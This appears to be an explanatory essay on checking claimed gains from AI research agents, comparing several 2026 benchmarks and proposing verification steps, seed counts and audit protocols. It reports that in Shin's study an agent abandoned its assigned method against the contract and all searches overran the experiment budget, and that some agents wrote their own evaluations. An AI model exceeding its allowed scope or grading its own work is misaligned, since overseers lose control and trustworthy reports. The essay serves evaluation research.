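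Most of this gain remains when the baseline is tuned. The best relaxation program was 3.37 times as efficient as untuned L-BFGS. Tuning made L-BFGS 1.47 times as efficient, so the program was still 2.29 times as efficient as the tuned version. The best tuned path method needed 1.9 to 7.3 times as many evaluations as five of the six path programs, and the sixth program matched it. These wins over well-tuned methods, on problems the agents had never seen, are much better evidence of algorithmic progress than the average of 1.81.

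A hundred iterations understates the effort, though, because the agents could copy from 41 earlier runs on relaxation and 27 on reaction paths. Woo also did not test how much an agent would have gained by continuing from only the best earlier program, so it is unclear from the study how much the full record helped.

### New problems of a different kind

The held-out relaxations were new to the agents but similar to the practice problems. They involved small molecules, metal clusters and crystals that started near a stable arrangement. Sella, an existing optimizer, needed 1.6 to 1.8 times as many force evaluations on these as the programs from the informed runs.

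Woo then tried the new programs on 500 drug-like molecules that started far from a stable arrangement. The programs needed 2.2 to 4.0 times as many evaluations as Sella and failed on between 5 and 126 of the molecules, while Sella failed on none. Despite their success in a blind test, they would be a worse choice than Sella for this kind of problem.

In separate work, another group had an agent modify Sella, and one resulting version needed 28% fewer evaluations than Sella on the same 500 molecules, so the earlier result was not a general limit on what agents can do with such molecules. Agents seem to have produced good optimizers for the kind of problem they practised on.

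A study of agent harnesses, the programs that connect a language model to its tools and manage its work, found weaker evidence of transfer. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026), researchers from Amazon, TU Dresden and Universität Hannover had language models improve harnesses for playing the interactive games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The new harnesses did better on the games used for development. On held-out games, the average gain was 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.44 to a gain of 7.35. Even after 2,025 evaluations, the result is compatible with both no transfer and a substantial gain.

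### When benchmark designers hold the evaluation

Woo alone designed the tests, ran the agents and analysed the results. Benchmarks give more independent evidence about how often agents succeed, because their designers set the same tasks, baselines and measures for every agent.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve the training algorithms in ten research repositories. An agent had four hours and could test its ideas with a quick substitute measure. Chi and colleagues then took only the agent's code, retrained the model from scratch for up to 12 hours, and scored the model with an evaluator the agent could not use. They ran the original algorithm under the same conditions.

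Chi and colleagues tested 29 configurations, each a combination of model, harness and reasoning effort, on all ten tasks. Of the 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original algorithm, including 19 that produced no usable model. The other 166, or 57%, matched or beat it. Many scores were very close to the original algorithm's, and the researchers did not repeat the runs with new seeds, so chance probably decided some of these outcomes.

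The task asked agents to redesign an algorithm, but in 141 of the 263 submissions that a language model classified, the agent had changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length or its hyperparameters. In the other 122, the agent had changed how the model learns. These submissions scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group, on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Stronger agents made this second kind of change more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference.

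For a harder test, *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took code that researchers had published with their papers, deleted the part containing each paper's main contribution and asked agents to write something better. The benchmark has 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science, such as databases, security and robotics. An agent had five hours and could submit versions to be scored on development problems. At the end it chose one version, which Mang and colleagues tested on a private set that included new problems.

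To pass a task, the final version had to meet a threshold for every measure on every problem. The thresholds were based on the deleted code's performance. The best of the 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). With one run per task, this figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and choosing the best of 12 agents probably makes it slightly too high. On 16 of the tasks, every agent failed.

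One successful submission shows that an agent can find a new idea and not just better settings. The task concerned private information retrieval, which lets someone read one entry of a database without the server learning which one. In the published method, the server sends one check value for every group of entries. The client needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal an earlier lookup. An agent running on the model Muse Wonder 1.0 had the server send two checksums instead. Only two of the client's own values could be out of date, and it knows which groups they belong to, so two checksums are enough to work out the value it needs. This reduced the data sent in every lookup without revealing more to the server. Mang and colleagues discovered the idea only when they read the code, because its score was barely different from those of much smaller improvements.

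In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 redesigned a circuit that decides which data packet a network device sends next. The new circuit was faster than the published one at every size tested, but it was larger and does not support the largest sizes the original was designed for. The score rewarded only speed, so it did not reflect either disadvantage.

The success rate was much lower in an earlier benchmark with an older model. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five recent machine learning papers, removed the new method from each repository and left the older methods as baselines. An agent running on GPT-5 tried each task three times, and only one of the 15 runs beat the best baseline. The agent could call the scoring program while it worked, so the test was not hidden, which should have made success easier.

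In a further experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the removed method. The results were still mostly poor, so lack of ideas was not the main obstacle. In one case, the agent understood the idea and wrote a sensible plan, but its program never generated the data the method needed.

### Why these rates don't compare with eleven out of eleven

Suwannik's agent succeeded on all eleven algorithms, but the studies define success in different ways:

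| Study | What the agent had to beat | What counted as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suwannik | A published result that the agent chose | A better score on one measure in any of up to 20 runs (38 in one case) | 11 of 11 |
| ResearchGym | The best older method in the repository | A better average score on the main problem | 1 of 15 |
| AI4AI-Bench | The original algorithm, run again | An equal or better score in one final test | 166 of 290 |
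| FrontierCS 2, best agent | The deleted code | Every threshold met on every problem | 28 of 48 |

AI4AI-Bench's success rate is 57% when every attempt is counted. If it used a rule like Suwannik's and counted a task as solved when any of the 29 configurations beat the baseline, the result would be ten out of ten. On one of those tasks, training a small model to write code, only two configurations beat the baseline. The better one scored 0.138 against the baseline's 0.127, a difference that could easily be luck.

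The choice of measure matters just as much. In FrontierCS 2, most of the runs that beat the published code on the overall score still failed because they missed at least one threshold. In a video generation task, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every clip, but the image quality was too low on two of them. A study that measured only speed would have counted it as a success. ResearchGym's only successful run would also have failed under the rules of FrontierCS 2, because it beat the baseline on one of the two main measures (0.589 against 0.448) but fell short on the other (0.525 against 0.573).

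Some algorithms are also far easier to improve than others. In AI4AI-Bench, 27 of the 29 configurations beat the original method for pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Only five did so for distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. If an agent had a 27 in 29 chance on each of eleven algorithms, it would succeed on all of them 46% of the time. At the distillation rate, succeeding on all eleven would be practically impossible. Given how Suwannik chose papers and targets, the eleven algorithms were probably closer to pruning than to distillation in how easy they were to improve.

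The agents also started with different material. Suwannik's agent had the published paper and, where available, its code. In FrontierCS 2 the agent had to replace the most important part of the code before it could improve on that part, although many of the papers are old enough that the models may have been trained on them. The models differ too. GPT-5, used in ResearchGym, is older than the Claude models that Suwannik used, which are older than Claude Opus 5.5.

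Recent reports give higher success rates on other sets of problems. According to EconoTimes (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. It had up to 12 hours to improve each working program before a hidden test. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Google Cloud that beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems, with an average relative gain of 25.2%. Both totals include the failures, which a list of successes would omit.

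Nam and colleagues also reran the agent's code and confirmed every reported number. This rules out many errors in the write-ups, but choosing a method by its score on the same test could still have inflated the results.

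## How to check a claimed gain, applied to the eleven

A full check takes seven steps, and rerunning the agent's code is only part of it. The table applies the steps to the invented document program, which had a claimed gain of 5.0 points and a true gain of 1.5.

| Step | What it removes | What it leaves | Gain in the example afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recover every run, including failures and dropped cases | Mismatches between the write-up and the runs | Luck and a weak baseline | 4.5 |
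| 2. Rerun the baseline on the same machine | Differences in hardware, software and data | Poor baseline settings | 4.5 |
| 3. Give the baseline an equal tuning budget | Baseline shortfall | Luck | 2.5 |
| 4. Fix one candidate | Any further selection | Luck already in its score | 2.5 |
| 5. Verify its outputs | Gains from wrong or incomplete answers | Luck on the problems used so far | 2.5 |
| 6. Rerun both methods on fresh seeds and held-out data | Inflation from selection | Chance in the rerun itself | 1.5 on average |
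| 7. Report an interval | Nothing, but it shows the remaining uncertainty | Doubt about other datasets and measures | 1.5, with a range |

The steps come in this order so that nobody scores anything on the held-out data until both programs are final. The baseline has to be tuned on the development data before then.

Recovering the runs lowers the claimed gain only where the write-up doesn't match the logs. It is useful mainly because the losing runs show how many tries the agent had and how widely the scores varied. Dropped cases also matter, because eleven successes in eleven attempts are better evidence than eleven in fifteen.

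AutoSOTA, the system whose records *Rehearse* analysed, runs the original code before changing anything. According to *AutoSOTA* (2026), published results often differ from what the same code produces on another system. If the rerun baseline does much worse than the published figure, the checker should find out why before going on, because a faulty installation of the old program would make any new program look like an improvement.

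Some developers build parts of the check into the search. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used agents to speed up GPU code and did not allow them to edit the baseline. Correctness tests ran before every timing, and a failed test stopped the benchmark.

### How many seeds a small gain needs

Suppose the noise is 0.5 points per run and the true gain is 0.3 points. If someone runs each method with n different seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n), where σ is the noise. A two-sided 5% test detects a true gain δ with a probability of 80% if

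δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(2σ²/n)

The difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and a further 0.84 puts 80% of the possible results above that line. Solving for n gives

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 44

| True gain (noise 0.5 points) | Seeds needed per method |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 392 |
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 4 |

The formula gives slightly too few seeds when samples are small, so a gain of 1.0 needs five or six. Running 44 seeds for each of two methods takes 44 minutes in total if each program finishes in 30 seconds, as most of Suwannik's do. With that many seeds, a measured gain of 0.3 has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.5.

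It is a mistake to put the claimed gain into this formula. In an earlier example, the best of twenty variants appeared to gain 1.09 points on average, of which only 0.29 were real. Someone who planned for a gain of 1.09 would use four seeds per method and have about a 13% chance of detecting the real gain.

If using the same seeds for both methods gives their scores a correlation of 0.5, the number of seeds falls by half, to 22.

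More seeds do not compensate for a small test set. Suppose the two document programs disagree on 5% of documents, whatever the seed. With 1,000 held-out documents, the choice of documents alone gives the measured gain a standard error of 0.7 points, more than twice the true gain. Detecting a gain of 0.3 points with 80% power would take about 44,000 documents. (The resemblance to 44 seeds is a coincidence.)

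Testing all eleven algorithms raises the chance of a false success. If every new program were exactly as good as its baseline, at least one would still appear significantly better 24% of the time. Dividing the 5% threshold by eleven corrects for this but raises the number of seeds needed from 44 to about 75. Even then, a real gain can fail the rerun, so one failure would not prove that a gain was false.

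### When the claim is a tenfold speed-up

A large speed-up needs far fewer repeats to confirm than a small one. If timings vary by 5% and three timings of each program give an average ratio of 10, the 95% interval runs from about 8.9 to 11.2. The checker should spend the remaining effort on whether the faster program is correct.

If the new program gives the right answer on 300 randomly chosen new inputs, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a program that fails on 1% of inputs would pass all 300 only 5% of the time. Random inputs can miss rare cases, so it also helps to look for inputs where the two programs disagree, as Woo's second agent did.

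What counts as a right answer depends on the task. A sorting program has to return exactly the same output as the old program, while a physics simulation has to match the old output within a stated tolerance. An approximate optimiser may return a different solution, so the fair comparison is how long each program takes to reach a solution of the same quality.

### SIREN, for a shortlist of candidates

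An agent may leave several promising versions, and the checker may want to choose between them and measure the result on the same new data. For this situation, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a procedure called SIREN. Unlike the rerun correction of Gunsilius and colleagues, it doesn't require restarting the agent. It works as follows:

1. After the search ends, the researchers freeze a shortlist of candidates.
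2. They take test questions that the search never used and split them randomly into two halves.
3. They score every candidate on one half and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. They score every candidate on the other half and calculate the weighted average of these scores.
5. They repeat this with other random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. To estimate the uncertainty, they randomly change how much each question counts, 2,000 times, and measure how much the result varies. The calculation includes each question's effect on the weights as well as on the final scores.

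If candidate k scores sₖ on the selection half, its weight is

exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where the sum covers all candidates and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best one.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned the prompts of eleven language models with two search methods and four budgets, which made 176 cases across the two subjects, and compared the reported scores with reference values. The winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate averaged within about 0.2 points of it. The winner's score matched the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of the 176 cases, and SIREN's estimate matched it in 167.

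These results make the winner's curse look larger than it was, because the reference uses SIREN's own weights. The experiments set τ to 1 and measured scores as fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the weights almost equal. Suppose one of ten candidates truly scores 40% and the other nine score 30%. The best candidate gets a weight of 10.9%, so SIREN reports 31.1%, although a user who deployed that candidate would get 40%. Much of the reported difference is therefore probably the gap between the best candidate and the average one.

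Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes errors with differences between reporting rules. When they compared each method with its own target, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. But this second comparison treats the available questions as the only ones that exist, so it counts a candidate's luck on them as ability. Neither comparison measures how far a winner's score would fall on new questions.

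In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 questions, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its conventional 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. Intervals around SIREN's estimate contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

SIREN's guarantees apply only to a fixed shortlist and to weights that change smoothly with the scores. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. With τ at 0.01, the best candidate in the 40% example would get over 99.9% of the weight, which is closer to what a user wants, but near-ties then make the weights jump between candidates. In simulations that put all the weight on the leader, the 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time.

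SIREN would add little to most of Suwannik's experiments. An agent that stops at its first success leaves one obvious candidate, which an ordinary held-out test can measure. Also, when the result is a runtime on a single dataset, there is no set of questions for SIREN to split.

### A search that leaves an audit trail

A researcher can also make the search itself easier to check. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapts Karpathy's Autoresearch for this purpose. The protocol uses four files:

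- A written contract states the goal, the rules and the number of experiments.
- One script contains the method, and the agent may edit only this file.
- A locked evaluator runs the script on fixed data and returns a score.
- A log records every experiment as kept, discarded or crashed.

After the search, the researcher scores the chosen method once on data that was never in the agent's workspace.

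Shin tried this on the problem of combining 23 forecasts of euro-area growth into one. A simple average is known to be hard to beat. Claude Code, with the same Opus 4.6 model that Suwannik sometimes used, ran three separate searches on data up to 2016. Shin then tested the three final methods on data from 2017 to 2025, assembled only after the searches had ended.

| Search | Experiments | Kept | Error reduction on search data | Error reduction on later data | Later data without 2020 |
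|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 42 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 228 | 61 | 49.0% | 18.9% | 26.1% |
| 3 | 201 | 46 | 19.2% | −8.9% | −16.5% |

All reductions are relative to the simple average. On the search data, all three methods beat the simple average and search 3 looked better than search 1, but on the later data search 3 was worse than the simple average. The gains shrank partly because of selection and partly because the economy changed, especially during the pandemic in 2020. The later data covers only 36 quarters, and the two methods that still beat the simple average did not do so by a statistically significant margin (p-values of 0.18 and 0.13).

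The log also shows that in search 2 the agent abandoned the method it was assigned. The contract required it to tune that method without combining it with others, but also encouraged "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. The agent's new method ranked the forecasters by past accuracy and corrected the combined forecast for recent errors. Nearly all of the gain on later data depended on this correction. Without it, the gain fell from 18.9% to 1.0%.

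Shin points out that written rules don't bind an agent the way code does. All three searches exceeded the approximate budget of 200 experiments. The language model may also have learned about the later period in training, even though the data was not in its workspace. The public archive contains the logs and final programs but not the code of every attempt, so outsiders can't recompute every logged score.

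Suwannik's prompt asked for a similar log, but the agent had no locked evaluator and wrote its own evaluation.

### What preregistration can add

Preregistration means publicly committing to a hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for it in behavioural experiments that use language models as participants. To show why, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number mentioned earlier. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the model, prompt and other choices.

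An algorithm search can't follow a plan this closely, because the agent has to react to its results. The natural time to register a plan is after the search and before the confirmatory rerun. The plan would name the exact candidate and baseline, their settings, the measure, the test data, the number of seeds and the result that would count as a success. It could also include decision rules, such as what to do if the baseline fails to reproduce.

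Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose what they tried before registering. Testing fifteen prompts before registering one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers need to know the number, and the final code doesn't show it.

John Horton and colleagues objected in 2023 that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes a hidden search easier, so a public commitment is more necessary. The reply is convincing about the need, but when a program runs in 30 seconds, someone could try it on the planned test, see that it wins, and then register the plan. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, although a public record makes this riskier. A stronger safeguard would be for another person to choose the seeds and test problems after registration.

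Preregistration doesn't correct a weak baseline. If the preregistered comparison is with an untuned program, a faithful rerun will reproduce the inflated gain.

### What is missing for all eleven cases

Suwannik planned to publish the improvements one by one, after checking that they were new and validating them fully. Searches up to early December 2026 found no such papers, no released code and no independent replication. The case-by-case assessment therefore covers how plausible each gain is and what a checker should do first.

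A reader cannot determine, for any of the eleven, how much the scores vary between seeds or repeated timings, or how well the published method would do with equal tuning. The missing run counts and unidentified dataset errors add to the uncertainty.

| Case | Main open question | Check to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial optimisation | Are the solutions as good as the old ones? | Time both programs to equal quality |
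| Image segmentation | Would an older exact method be as fast? | Compare with existing exact methods |
| Bioinformatics | Is the output the same? | Compare outputs on new inputs of many sizes |
| Distributed systems | Did memory use or the slowest lookups get worse? | Measure both under the same load |
| Graph learning | Is the gain due to tuning or noise? | Tune both methods and use new seeds |
| Data streaming | Does the gain hold beyond 10 KB? | Test several memory sizes and new streams |
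| Explainable AI | Are the explanations still accurate? | Measure accuracy and sparsity together |
| Molecular simulation | Is the simulation better, or only the temperature reading? | Compare other physical quantities |
| Pattern mining | Is the new program faster than the paper's own method? | Run all three programs |
| Network security | How does the published method do in the new simulator? | Run both methods on the same networks |
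| Computational physics | Is the reported speed-up real? | Rerun every standard test case |

In *RSI-Forge* (2026), agents tried to improve reproduced baselines in 120 environments built from research papers, and at least one session succeeded in 68 of them. The median baseline score, on a normalised scale, was 0.46 in those 68 environments and 0.76 in the rest, so agents tended to succeed where the baseline left more room for improvement. Suwannik's prompt told the agent to look for such targets.

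### Large speed-ups

Timing noise can't explain factors of 10 or more, so the main doubts are whether the old and new programs produce equivalent results, and whether they use the same programming language and hardware. In combinatorial optimisation, the agent reported a program 193 times as fast as the old one, with "consistently near-optimal" solutions. If the old program finds better solutions, part of the speedup comes from accepting worse ones. The old program's paper also came from a student seminar, and its code may be slow for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. A fair test would run both methods in the same language on the same computer.

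The bioinformatics result has more internal support. The reported speed-up was about three times as large on large inputs as on typical ones. Rewriting a program in a faster language usually speeds it up by a similar factor at every input size, while a better algorithm often gives a larger speed-up as the input grows. The pattern fits the agent's explanation that it redesigned the algorithm, but two figures are not enough to confirm this, and the program's output still needs checking.

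In image segmentation, the agent claimed to find the global optimum more than 1,000 times as fast. Anyone with the program could check whether its solutions are optimal on small images by trying every possible solution. An optimal score doesn't guarantee a more useful segmentation, so the checker should also test whether the result meets users' needs.

This may also be the case in which the agent replaced an approximate search with dynamic programming, although Suwannik doesn't say so. One common form of segmentation divides an image by brightness, and researchers have used dynamic programming for this since 1980, according to *Dynamic Programming Framework for Discovering Count and Values of Multilevel Image Thresholding* (2026). If the agent did the same, the gain over the published method could be real, but the fairest comparison would be with one of the older exact methods.

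The gain in distributed systems, a lookup more than twice as fast, is small enough for differences in setup to matter. New data structures often use more memory to save time, and a lookup that is faster on average can still be slower in the worst case.

### Accuracy and similar scores

Noise, tuning and the choice of dataset matter more for these four gains. The risk is clearest for graph learning, because the agent needed 38 runs. If the noise were one percentage point, the best of 38 versions with no real improvement would appear to gain about 2.1 points. Luck alone therefore couldn't explain a gain of eight points unless the noise were close to four points, but unequal tuning could. If the 8% is a relative increase, the gain in points is smaller and luck is a more plausible explanation.

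Suwannik's table attributes the 8% gain in graph learning to replacing the algorithm, but the agent may also have changed other things. *RSI-Forge* found that 77% of the successful sessions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 34% of those by Claude Opus 5 included parameter tuning. Its labels record what the agents did, not which activity caused the gain. To separate the causes, someone could run the published algorithm with the agent's settings and data preparation and see how much of the 8% remains.

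For the other three, Suwannik gives only the direction of the change. In data streaming, the agent reported a higher F1 when the program had 10 KB of memory. A compact representation should help most when memory is scarce, so the advantage may shrink or disappear with more memory. Lower sparsity means that an explanation uses fewer features. This makes it easier to read, but it may describe the model's behaviour less accurately, so lower sparsity is an improvement only if accuracy does not fall.

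The molecular simulation result is somewhat more reassuring because the error fell at every value the agent tested. But tests that use the same simulated material and seeds are not independent. Also, if the better momentum estimator changes only how the program calculates temperature from the atoms' motion, the motion itself may be no more accurate than before.

### Changed comparisons and the physics report

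In pattern mining, the factor of 6.4 compares the agent's program with a classical method, not with the paper's proposed algorithm. A checker needs to resolve the mismatch in pattern counts before timing anything, because a program that finds fewer patterns has less work to do. All three programs should be run with the same definition of a pattern.

The network security result is the hardest to interpret. The agent's substitute simulator may contain easier attacks, which could double the success rate without any improvement in the defence. The sample is also smaller, at 50 networks, and how much uncertainty this adds depends on the success rates, which are not reported. If each network counts as one success or failure, a rise from 15 to 31 successes out of 50 would be too large to explain by chance. A rise from 2 to 5 would also more than double the rate, but it could easily be luck. Running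 the published defence in the new simulator would make the comparison fair, although the result would apply only to that simulator.

The computational physics gain has a plausible mechanism, since the agent's code skips a time-consuming intermediate calculation, but the evidence for the speed-up is the unverified AI-generated report. A checker would need to confirm that the shortcut leaves the physical results unchanged within a stated tolerance, then time both versions on every standard case and report all the timings, including cases where the new code is slower.
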